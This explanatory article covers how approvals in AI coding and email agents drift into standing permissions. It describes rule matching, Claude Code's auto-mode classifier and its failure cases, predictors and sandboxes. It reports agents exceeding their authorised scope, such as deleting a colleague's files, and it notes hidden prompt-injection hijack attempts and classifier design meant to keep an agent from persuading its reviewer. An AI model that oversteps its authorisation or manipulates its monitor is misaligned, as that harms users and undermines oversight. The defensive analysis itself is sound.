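# How One-Off Approvals Become Standing Permissions in AI Agents, and How to Prevent It

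## How permission for one action becomes permission for many

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it act through tools, for example by sending an email, changing a file or running a command on the user's computer. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 research designs for controlling such agents and tried out five commercial products. The commercial products relied heavily on prompts that ask the user to approve an action before it happens.

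An approval prompt seems to concern one action, but approving it often permits more. The product may save the answer and apply it to later requests. An email account that the user connected for one job may stay connected, the job may be scheduled to repeat, and the agent may gain access to new tools. After a few months, the agent can be carrying out a set of actions every week that nobody approved as a whole.

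### From the click to the action

When a user asks an agent to send one customer a reminder about an overdue invoice, the language model can produce a tool call, which is a machine-readable request for an action outside the conversation. The request names the tool and gives its inputs, such as the recipient and the text. The model cannot send the email itself. *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Claude's maker, Anthropic, states that the model "never runs anything on its own".

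The harness is the software that carries out the model's tool calls, stores the settings and determines when to prompt the user. It passes each result back to the model, which produces another tool call or a final answer. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the harness to the kernel, the core of an operating system that controls access to the machine's resources, and the model to an untrusted user whose requests the kernel has to check.

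For agents built on its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic documents six checks between a tool call and the action. Leaving aside some special cases, they run in this order:

1. Hooks, which are pieces of code that the developer has added, can block the call.
2. Deny rules block any call that matches them.
3. Ask rules send a matching call to the user for confirmation.
4. The permission mode of the session can approve whole classes of action, such as file edits.
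5. Allow rules approve any call that matches them.
6. A call that nothing has settled so far goes to the application's own approval step, which normally means a prompt to the user.

At the last step, everything stops until an answer arrives, and Anthropic notes that the wait can go on indefinitely. Pressing "Allow" gives the user's approval for a proposed action, at a particular moment and for a particular task. The harness may use the approval once and discard it, or store it as a grant, which is a record it checks when the model proposes a later action.

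The same prompt can offer both one-time approval and standing permission. When Claude Code needs approval to run a command, its prompt offers "Yes" and, on the next line, "Yes, and don't ask again" for a stated kind of command. The second answer saves an allow rule that, according to Anthropic, also applies to future sessions in the same project. From then on, the rule approves matching calls at step 5, and the user sees no prompt. This can surprise developers too, because those calls also skip any safety check they have built into step 6.

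To send the email, the agent still needs a credential, which is a piece of data such as a password, key or token that shows an outside service that the agent may act for the user. The user usually supplies one by setting up a connector, a link between the agent and a service such as email, files or accounts. The email service checks the credential but ordinarily can't tell whether the user clicked "Allow" for this message.

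Permission therefore exists in at least two places, and withdrawing it from one does not withdraw it from the other. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a typical case in which someone revokes an approval after the agent has read it and prepared its request, but the service still applies the change and reports success.

### Ability, tools and authority

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes three things that are often conflated in discussions of what an agent "can do": competence, affordance and authority. Competence is what the agent can infer or plan, such as which customers are late and how to word a reminder to each. Affordance is what the harness lets the agent request. Without an email tool, for example, the agent can write a reminder but can't request that it be sent. Authority is what the surrounding system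 will allow to happen on the user's behalf.

A better model makes an agent more competent, but Zhang and Zhang argue that good performance is not enough to justify loosening an agent's permissions. A good record shows only that the agent is likely to use its authority effectively. It does not show that the agent will withstand a malicious instruction hidden in an email, or that a newly added tool has the same effects as the old one. Much of the record also comes from the same session whose permissions would be widened.

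Users can similarly mistake written instructions for enforced rules. Telling the agent "only ever send one reminder per customer" influences what the model tries to do, but the harness will still let a second reminder through if its rules allow it. Anthropic says that Claude Code, not the model, enforces the product's permission rules. Pirch and colleagues found that security guidance in the instruction files of the open-source agents they studied works only through the model, so text the model reads later can override it.

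Drift concerns authority. The other two matter because they change what an agent can do with a permission it already has. For example, permission to send any email gives an agent much more power once it can read the whole customer ledger than when it can see only one invoice, even though the permission itself hasn't changed.

Reviewers should also check what the harness actually blocks, which may be less than its settings page suggests. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, the control over file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that handled incoming text. An attacker who compromised that code would have faced no further barrier to the file access control.

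### Drift, and how it differs from delegation

A standing permission is a grant or credential that lets later actions run without a new approval. Drift is the gradual change from permission for one action to standing permission for many, without a decision to allow the whole. It has four main routes:

- Remembered approvals: the harness stores a yes and applies it to later actions that match.
- Retained credentials: the connection that one task needed goes on working after the task, and some credentials renew themselves without the user.
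- Scheduled or triggered runs: the agent repeats a job at set times, or whenever some event occurs, with nobody there to ask.
- Accumulated tools: each new tool or connector can widen what earlier grants and existing jobs are able to reach.

These routes reinforce one another. A job that starts at six in the morning cannot count on anyone to answer a prompt, so whoever sets it up has good reason to store the approvals and credentials. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore identifies scheduled agents as the most dependent on stored permission. When new tools are added later, the prompts are already gone. Zhang and Zhang give the example of a coding agent with permission to diagnose a failing test. It later replaces its local test routine with one that uses the network, or hands the next stage to a helper agent that publishes software. If the original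 permission is still active, the changed agent inherits it, even though the user assessed only the earlier version.

Standing permission is legitimate when someone entitled to decide has reviewed the whole arrangement (which actions, which recipients, for how long) and agreed to it. A firm may well want a reminder to go out every Monday to every customer who is thirty days late, and approving each one would waste staff time. Zhang and Zhang, who are wary of broad grants, accept that a narrow grant that can't be changed eventually either keeps a useful agent from finishing its work or brings back the repeated confirmations that wear users down.

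Many individual approvals are no substitute for a decision to grant standing permission. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. Participants' decisions about a request depended on its scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and the environment the agent was running in. A stored grant that records only the kind of action omits most of these considerations. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may keep approving requests out of fatigue. The evidence is self-reported by software professionals, and office workers using an invoice agent may behave differently, though they are probably at least as tired of prompts.

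A rule written in advance can also leave the decision for later. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants could set standing rules for an agent and chose "ask" for most of them. Many actions outside their original requests then went ahead because the participants approved them when the agent asked. The paper recommends that an interface make clear what a rule settles now and what it leaves for later.

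Claude Code goes some way towards this. According to Anthropic, it offers "don't ask again" options only when the prompt can show everything they would allow. The user can then see which actions a rule covers today, but not what else the agent will be connected to in a month.

### The invoice reminder, day by day

The following case is invented. Each step in it is ordinary, and each has a sensible reason.

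| Day | What the user does | What stays in force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Presses a button to send one reminder about one overdue invoice, and connects email and the accounts so that the agent can do it | Two connectors, with credentials that still work after the email has gone |
| 3 | Gets the same prompt for another reminder and picks "always allow" | A grant that lets the agent send email without a prompt |
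| 8 | Makes the job weekly | A schedule that starts the agent when nobody is present |
| 30 | Adds a payments connector, to see which customers have already paid | A further credential, and a further tool within reach of the weekly job |
| 90 | Changes jobs | All of the above, and the agent is still sending reminders every week |

The user never considered whether an agent with access to email, accounts and payments should write to customers every week indefinitely. The choice on day 8 came closest to a real delegation, and might have been one if the screen had shown the connectors and the "always allow" from day 3 alongside the new schedule. By day 90, even a well-designed prompt would be hard to answer well, because the person answering it no longer does that work.

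The case also contains residual authority, which is permission that can still be used after the task that justified it has ended. It exists from day 1, not just at day 90, because the two credentials remain after the first email is sent.

### Least privilege and the passage of time

The standard for judging all this is least privilege: every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes it among eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of programs to examine when someone has misused a privilege.

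For the invoice agent on day 1, the smallest set of permissions is to read one invoice and send one email. Once the agent has sent the reminder, the job is over and it needs no permissions, so a grant that was exactly right a minute earlier is now too large. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a blind spot in how people usually apply least privilege, because they size a permission when they issue it and don't review it later. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) uses the title term for the same condition in coding agents, where access that one subtask needed remains available after the subtask ends.

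Saltzer and Schroeder saw part of this problem in 1975. Another of their principles, complete mediation, requires the system to check authority on every access to every object. They add that designers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, and that the system must update remembered results when authority changes. "Always allow" is a remembered result of this sort. Its purpose is to spare the user an interruption rather than to save computing time, but the system must still keep it up to date.

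Programmers know a closely related problem as the gap between time of check and time of use. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines it as checking a resource's state before using it, when the state can change in between and invalidate the check. In the classic example, a program confirms that a user may write to a file and then opens the file by name. An attacker who swaps the file between the two steps makes the program write to a different file.

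In that example the gap is a fraction of a second. For the invoice agent, 87 days separate the click on "always allow" from the reminder that goes out on day 90. The harness does check for a matching rule on day 90 and finds one, but the check does not take into account why the user created the rule.

Failures of this kind occur in deployed software. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, all since fixed, from three agent products. In five of them, an approval had survived a change in the facts it depended on, such as a rewritten script or a tightened policy. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the approval had never covered what the agent did. Designers have to guard against both, and a fresh check at the moment of action helps only if it compares the exact action with what the user approved. The 17 cases do not show how common such failures are. They also exclude problems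 like the invoice agent's almost by definition, because advisories report defects and that agent's rule was still working as designed on day 90.

MITRE's suggested remedies include locking the resource before the check and shortening the time between check and use. Neither helps much when a permission is meant to last. The alternative is to check again before each action, which works when the system can see what has changed. The harness can compare a script's contents with the version the user approved, but a change of purpose is harder to detect. Zhang and Zhang point out that when a coding task moves from testing to publishing, the consequences of the next action change even though the model, the harness and the list of tools stay the same. The user's change of job on day 90 similarly alters no file, rule or credential on the agent's side, so a check limited to those would let the reminder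 go out.

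## Deciding when to ask the user and when to remember the answer

In the invoice case, a prompt before each reminder would give the user who changed jobs a chance to say that the reminders should stop, which is the main argument for asking. The main argument against is that people who answer many prompts stop reading them. A designer has five ways to settle whether an action goes ahead:

- Ask every time. The user judges each case as it stands now, but every question interrupts the work and uses up attention.
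- Remember the answer as a grant. This suits frequent, harmless actions, but the grant stays the same when circumstances change.
- Predict the answer. A model estimates from earlier decisions what the user would say. A wrong guess means the agent acts on a permission that nobody gave.
- Hand the decision to an automated reviewer, which is a model or classifier that allows or blocks proposed actions in place of the user. It doesn't get tired, but it can judge only by the information it receives.
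- Confine the agent so that no question is needed, for example in a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses its commands can reach. Confinement limits the damage from mistakes, but it can't cover work whose whole purpose is to affect the outside world.

The choice depends mostly on whether anyone can undo the action and how much harm a mistake would do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. Only 0.8% of the nearly one million tool calls in its sample, from businesses and developers building on the company's models, appeared irreversible. A model classified the calls, and about half came from software engineering. But if the figure is roughly right, an agent that asked only about irreversible actions would rarely ask. The invoice agent would ask often, because its job is to send emails.

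The software practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues studied made similar distinctions. They were fairly comfortable with bounded, low-risk access but much stricter about sensitive data, privileged access and destructive actions.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that sets in as people answer one prompt after another. Much of the data on it comes from Anthropic's August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which explained why an automated reviewer would replace most prompts in the company's coding agent. Users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concerned routine commands that should have been approved, so the figure alone doesn't show that people weren't reading. But users rejected 39% of the work plans that Claude Code presented for approval.

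A likely reason is that users have opinions about plans. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, but only 20% of those on how to do it. When a prompt asks about a command, the user therefore has to judge something they have mostly left to the agent. Users can also reject a plan because they want a different design, so the 39% is not a pure measure of caution.

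The August post also reports an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the answer. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%). The reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused only six that the reviewer allowed. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat.

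Anthropic commissioned this study and used it to justify a product decision. The testers were also not working on their own code, and people whose own files are at risk may well read more carefully, so the 13.6% is a weak estimate of how a careful owner would perform. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares people who saw it early in a session with others who saw it late. The decline is still easier to believe than the 13.6%, because it fits older research on how people get used to security warnings.

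People did much better in an independent experiment with a different set-up. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 participants without a software background approved or refused each of 18 actions in a simulated day, and they blocked about 60% of those that went beyond their instructions. The prompts described each action in plain language, and the whole study took about 11 minutes. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but the second suggests that people can check an agent's actions when the prompts are few and readable.

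Many approval prompts are hard to interpret. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and traced 105 partly to user review. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. People chose which problems to report, so these figures don't show how often such prompts cause harm.

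Users who tire of permission prompts can switch them off. According to Anthropic's settings data, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) by June 2026, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic's post gives 5% for rules that allow any shell command and another 43% for rules that allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can run other commands. The post does not make clear whether those are shares of all users or only of users with a rule. It also reports that 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode.

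These figures record what people did in their own work, so they avoid the main weakness of the tester study, but they don't show why people acted as they did. Some of those sessions may have run inside an isolated machine, where skipping prompts is reasonable. Even so, a product that asks about everything can end up with broader standing permissions than its designer would have offered, because users write their own rules to stop the questions.

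If users approve nearly every prompt of a certain kind, either the prompt is unnecessary or nobody is reading it, and the designer should change it in both cases. Answers that arrive faster than anyone could read the request suggest that users aren't reading, as does a settings file full of wildcard rules.

### Less approving, more interrupting

The February autonomy study offers a more favourable reading of the same behaviour. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions, used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but now do so by watching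 the work and stepping in instead of approving each step.

That may be right, but the figures also fit other explanations, some of which the study lists. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. New users supervised by approving actions because that was Claude Code's default at the time. The comparison may also partly reflect differences between people, since anyone who reached 750 sessions within a few months of signing up is an unusually heavy user.

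Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of these interruptions may have stopped an action the user hadn't authorised, but most seem to concern the quality and speed of the work. The study doesn't measure how often an interruption came in time to prevent harm.

Supervising an agent by interrupting it works only if someone is watching and has time to stop a mistake before it takes effect. A programmer who sees an agent rewriting the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version, but a user who sees the invoice agent send a reminder to the wrong customer can't undo it. Anthropic argues that legally requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The evidence for this is stronger in coding, where tests and version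 history catch many errors, than in email or payments.

### How an automated reviewer works

Claude Code's automated reviewer is called auto mode. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the product's current documentation, it is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan. With some exceptions, a proposed action goes through these steps:

1. The user's allow, ask and deny rules settle any action that matches them.
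2. Claude Code permits actions that only read, and edits to files in the working directory.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, which is a second model that allows or blocks the action.
4. If the classifier blocks, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the job.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. The first gives a single yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about only the actions the first flags, then decides. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4% of them.

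The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of most tools. The explanations are left out so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action. Leaving out the results keeps malicious text in a web page or file away from the classifier, and a separate check scans them for such text before the agent receives them. But the classifier then lacks some context. For example, if the agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job in a list or made it up.

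The classifier's instructions treat anything the agent decides on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches", for example, doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them. An approval the user types into the conversation has to name the specific action, and Anthropic says it normally covers that action once. This is a sensible default against drift, because later actions of the same kind need new approval unless the user has said the permission is standing.

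A prohibition stated in conversation is less secure than a deny rule. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to upload code until the user lifts the restriction. But Claude Code doesn't save the restriction as a rule, so it can be lost when the harness condenses the earlier conversation in a long session. Anyone who needs a guarantee should write a deny rule.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In an unattended run with no way to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on. Such systems seem to prompt users rarely. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, reports that about 7% of chats using its automated reviewer are interrupted at least once.

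When auto mode starts, Claude Code also suspends rules that allow any shell command, any use of an interpreter, or any script run through a package manager. Claude Code checks allow rules before the classifier, so a rule allowing every Python command would let the most dangerous actions skip the classifier. Narrow rules, such as one for a particular test command, stay in force. Anthropic admits that its list of dangerous rules is bound to be incomplete.

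Claude Code keeps the suspended rules and restores them as soon as the user leaves auto mode. Someone who switches to manual approval to be more careful can therefore end up with less protection, because an old rule allowing Python commands lets them run without a prompt or a classifier check. Users should check which allow rules they still have before switching.

### What the reviewer misses

The 89% in the tester study came from clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic also tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which its agent had gone too far while trying to help, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but treated something the user had said as consent, sometimes an earlier approval of a similar action. So an automated reviewer can turn one approval into permission for the next action, even without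 a stored rule. Anthropic says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

The August post reports other results that favour the reviewer. Among real sessions that the company's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm that Anthropic hired, tried to hijack agents with malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode, though, so most of that resistance came from the models themselves.

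Independent testing has produced much worse results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Each task had a defined set of things the agent was allowed to change. The table shows how each product's reviewer handled its own agent's actions.

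| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three showed a statistically significant difference between how often it blocked forbidden actions and how often it blocked permitted ones.

These results are compatible with the 89%, because the mistakes were of a different kind. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets, and the agent proposed deleting a colleague's files as well. The command didn't look dangerous, and the request hadn't said whose files to delete. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a limit that wasn't in the request or in anything the tools had returned, so a person reading the same text would probably have missed many of them too.

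Yang and colleagues then stated the limits in each request and had the reviewers judge the same actions again. The reviewers approved 8–26% of the out-of-scope actions, down from 67–92%, and blocked fewer legitimate ones. Using a stronger model as reviewer didn't reliably help. Claude Opus 5.5 missed only one out-of-scope action in 24, but that was because it refused to answer at the second stage, which Claude Code counts as a block. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

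The researchers took those statements from the answer key, so the improvement is a best case, and the Claude Code figures come from only 24 actions. Specific instructions still seem useful in practice, because "Send one reminder to this customer about this invoice" gives a reviewer a clear limit to apply, which "chase the late payers" does not.

A reviewer that refers doubtful actions to the user also depends on how well the user answers. In one group in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a model decided which actions needed a person's approval. It referred all seven actions that went beyond the instructions, but participants approved them 46% of the time.

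### Turning the reviewer on is a standing permission

A user who switches to an automated reviewer grants an unusually open-ended standing permission. They agree in advance to whatever its classifier allows, and the vendor can later change the classifier or its rules.

Users can also easily grant auto mode in passing. In manual mode, Anthropic adds the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode" to prompts about shell commands. One click approves the current command and lets the reviewer make most of the decisions for the rest of the session. The prompt for approving a plan has a similar option, "Yes, and use auto mode", with which a user who has read the plan closely also allows commands they will never see. People who have never chosen a mode get auto mode by default, with a notice the first time.

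The settings that define what the classifier trusts are also standing permissions. Anthropic lets organisations list the code repositories, storage locations and web domains they consider their own, so that the classifier stops blocking routine work there. Each entry stays trusted until someone removes it, even if the project it was added for ended last year.

Deny and ask rules still apply in auto mode, so designers can use them to keep some decisions from the reviewer. An organisation could let a reviewer approve an agent's file searches and calculations but use an ask rule to send every outgoing email to the user for approval. Without such a rule, the user may learn about an approved action only by looking at a log.

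### Predicting what the user would say

An automated reviewer judges whether an action is safe and authorised, while a predictor estimates how a particular user would answer. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built such a predictor for requests to share personal data.

In the first part of the study, 205 people in the United States were asked to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools for travel, banking, health and other purposes. There were four possible answers: always share, share but ask next time, refuse but ask next time, and never share. A quarter of the questions included data that the tool didn't need.

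The predictor combined two methods. A language model received the person's earlier decisions, along with details such as age group and attitude to privacy. A second system found participants with similar histories and passed on their choices, much as a shopping site recommends products. Together they predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when Wu and colleagues counted only the most confident predictions, but those covered 25.9% of requests, so the user would still have to answer the other three quarters.

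The predictor's mistakes matter more than its average accuracy. It would have granted 15.2% of the requests that participants wanted to refuse, and more than a quarter of such requests for employment details and travel history. For payment details it was right only 59.1% of the time, mostly because it refused requests that people would have allowed, which is somewhat inconvenient for the user.

Predictions are also less accurate for new users. With no earlier decisions from the user, accuracy was 66.9%. A program that always allowed sharing would have scored about 69%, because that was the share of decisions in the data that gave permission, but it would also have shared everything people wanted to keep private. Decisions from one to four earlier queries raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points.

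The test also left out both answers that included "ask me next time". Wu and colleagues trained and tested the predictor only on "always" and "never", so its accuracy is unknown for cases in which people wanted to keep the decision. Even a correct prediction of the user's answer can lead to a bad permission. When participants mistakenly believed that a tool needed some data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time, and a predictor trained on those answers would learn to predict approval in such cases.

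Predicting the user's answer is most defensible for low-stakes preferences that the user can easily correct, such as whether a music service may see their listening history. For money or identity documents, a predictor could suggest an answer but leave the decision to the user. Salerno and colleagues' warning about reading repeated approvals as a preference is especially relevant here, because a predictor would learn as readily from approvals that users gave when tired as from those they considered carefully.

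### Confining the agent instead of asking

Unlike the other options, a sandbox doesn't depend on anyone judging the action correctly. If a command can't reach the customer ledger, it can't damage the ledger, regardless of why the model issued it. Sandboxing can also greatly reduce prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatically approving sandboxed actions cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%.

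A sandbox protects the user only if it is set up correctly. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Users who hit these limits may loosen the sandbox for one task and leave it that way. Claude Code's auto mode addresses this problem for network access by opening approved addresses for a single command only. The agent lists the addresses the command needs, and the classifier reviews them together with the command.

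An agent that has to send emails can't work entirely inside a sandbox, but its designer can confine part of the job. The invoice agent could have a tool that writes drafts but can't send them. Or its sending tool could accept only the address on the current invoice.

### Choosing for each kind of action

The evidence supports different defaults for different actions, even within the same agent.

| Kind of action | Example | Reasonable default | What to watch for |
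|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo, low stakes | Draft a reminder | Confine the agent and don't ask | Access that is wider than the settings suggest |
| Frequent reading of ordinary data | Check whether an invoice is paid | Remember a narrow answer | New tools that make the same access more powerful |
| Many varied technical steps | Run commands while repairing a program | Automated reviewer with the limits stated, plus ask rules for irreversible steps | Ordinary-looking commands aimed at the wrong target |
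| Hard to undo, modest stakes | Send a reminder to one customer | Ask, until someone responsible approves a standing arrangement | Approvals that become automatic |
| Hard to undo, high stakes | Make a payment or delete the ledger | Ask every time, or block | Prompts that don't show the real effect |

On day 3 of the invoice case, the prompt for the second reminder should have shown the customer, the amount and the text, with no "always allow" option. If the number of reminders grew, the harness could show a week's reminders on one screen and ask for approval once. The list would look more like a plan than a command, and people seem to examine plans more closely, although none of these studies tested batches of emails.

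The user also needs more than one way to refuse. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish between rejecting a single action and rejecting the whole approach. A user who declines a payment reminder because the customer paid that morning still wants the agent to send the others. But if the user declines because someone else now handles invoices, they need an option that stops the agent from proposing any more reminders.

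## Choosing how much a remembered approval covers

A remembered approval is useful only if it also covers actions that differ a little from the one the user saw. How much they can differ depends on what the harness writes down:

1. When the user says yes, the harness has the details of the action: the tool, the command or other inputs, the file or recipient it affects, and the project the agent is working in.
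2. The harness saves some of these details as a rule and discards the others.
3. When the model proposes another action, the harness compares it with the saved details. If they match, the action runs without a prompt, however much everything else has changed.

Zhang and colleagues found that when a user gives lasting approval to a command in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, it saves only the command root (the program's name). Suppose the user approves "chmod 644 note.txt" this way. The chmod command changes who may read, alter or run a file, and 644 lets the owner edit the note and everyone else on the computer read it. The stored rule permits every chmod command, so if the agent later runs "chmod 777 payroll.csv", which lets anyone on the computer read and change the payroll file, the user won't see a prompt.

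Other designs would keep more or less of the same command:

| What the rule keeps | What it later allows without a prompt |
|---|---|
| Tool name: the shell | Any command, including one that deletes files |
| Command root: chmod | Any change to the permissions of any file |
| Command prefix: chmod 644 | Making any file readable by everyone on the computer |
| Exact command: chmod 644 note.txt | The same text again, perhaps in a folder with a different note.txt |
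| Exact resource: chmod on this particular note.txt | Any change to this file's permissions, including 777 |

Approving an exact command fixes its wording, but the file it refers to can still vary. Approving an exact resource fixes the file but allows any other inputs. A rule that approves every command starting with "chmod 644" doesn't limit the most important part, the file name, because it comes last. Prefixes work better when the opening words determine what the command does, as with "git status", which reports which files have changed regardless of the options that follow.

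### The details of matching

When Claude Code asks for permission to run "npm test", which runs a project's tests, it offers to stop asking for "npm test *". The prompt shows this rule, which is wider than the command because the asterisk stands for any further text. Anthropic advises users who write their own rules to put the asterisk after the word that determines what the program does. For example, "git log *" permits only viewing a project's history, but "git *" permits everything git can do, including publishing code. The space before the asterisk also matters, because "ls *" covers only the command that lists files, while "ls*" also covers lsof, a different program.

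As with rules for Python, a prefix rule for any program that runs other commands can permit almost anything. Anthropic's example is "devbox run *", which would also allow a command that deletes the current folder. Claude Code has safeguards for some cases. For instance, a general rule for the search command "find" doesn't cover its options for deleting files.

Rules about a command's inputs often fail to match commands the user meant to allow. A rule that permits downloads from GitHub with the curl program may not match if an option comes before the address, or if the address starts with "https" instead of "http". The user then sees a prompt for something they thought they had already approved, and may write a broader rule to avoid seeing it again.

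One line can also contain several commands. When a user gives lasting approval to such a line, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needs one, up to five. Codex splits simple lines and checks each part, but treats a more complicated script as a single command. JetBrains' agent, Junie, is stricter and always asks about commands that span several lines (JetBrains, 2026).

Approvals for connectors are often much coarser. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) observe in *Options, Not Clicks* that Claude Code and Cursor have fairly detailed rules for their built-in tools but offer only whole-tool approval for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. According to Anthropic's documentation, a saved allow rule can name an MCP tool but can't restrict its inputs, so "Always allow" for an email connector would cover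 every recipient and every attachment. Gemini CLI gives more control to people who write their own rules, because a rule can test a tool's inputs against a pattern (Google, *Policy engine*).

Li and colleagues also point out that limiting a rule to one project doesn't limit what the tool can reach. A user may permit a search tool only while the agent is working in the sales folder, but the tool can still search the user's whole home folder during that work.

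Products also differ in where and how long a saved rule applies. Claude Code remembers approval of a command for the whole code repository but forgets approval of a file edit when the session ends. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex saves approved commands in a file for the user rather than for a single project, and Zhang and colleagues confirmed that such a rule works in other projects. A Codex allow rule also lets the command run outside the sandbox, so one approval can remove both the prompt and the sandbox restrictions.

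In Gemini CLI, a lasting approval applies to the current mode and every more permissive one. An approval given in the read-only planning mode, the strictest of the four, therefore applies in all four modes. Google treats such an approval as a deliberate decision to trust the tool everywhere, but someone who chose planning mode out of caution may not expect it to apply in the other modes.

A saved approval can also conflict with a prohibition. Claude Code checks deny rules first, Codex applies the strictest matching rule, and Gemini CLI applies the matching rule with the highest priority. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, uses the last matching rule, but saved approvals never override a deny rule in the configuration, according to OpenCode's *Permissions*. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *When Answering Is Administering*, found that saved approvals did override prohibitions in some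 released agents. They conclude that saving an approval is safe only if the resulting rule covers just the approved call or ranks no higher than any deny rule.

### What eight coding agents store

Zhang and colleagues examined the source code of eight coding agents, most of them in versions released in August or September 2026. In each, they found where the harness decides whether to ask for approval, then traced the code back to the user's answer and noted which details were kept. To check their reading of the code, they created grants in the normal way, changed one detail of the action at a time, and recorded whether the agent asked again.

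| Agent | What it stores | What a later action has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | Allow rule | Tool name |
| Gemini CLI | Allow rule | Command root |
| Codex | Allow rule | Command prefix |
| OpenCode | Allow rule | Exact command |
| Cline | Configuration | Setting for a type of capability |
| Continue | Configuration | Policy for the tool |
| OpenHands | Permission within a session | None listed |
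| Aider | Deny rule | Identity of the prompt |

According to Goose's *Managing Tool Permissions*, users set each tool to "Always Allow", "Ask Before" or "Never Allow". This works reasonably well for a tool that only reads files. But Goose treats the shell as one tool, so a user who chooses "Always Allow" to run one script has approved every shell command.

Two entries may not match the reader's installed version. Zhang and colleagues found exact-command matching in OpenCode 1.18.29, but version 2's documentation describes prefix matching. Approving "git status --short" in version 2 may save a rule for all later "git status" commands in the project. Earlier OpenCode documentation also described prefix matching, but those approvals ended with the session. The researchers examined Continue's VS Code extension. In the command-line version, choosing "don't ask again" writes to a permanent file,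 according to Continue's *Tool Permissions*.

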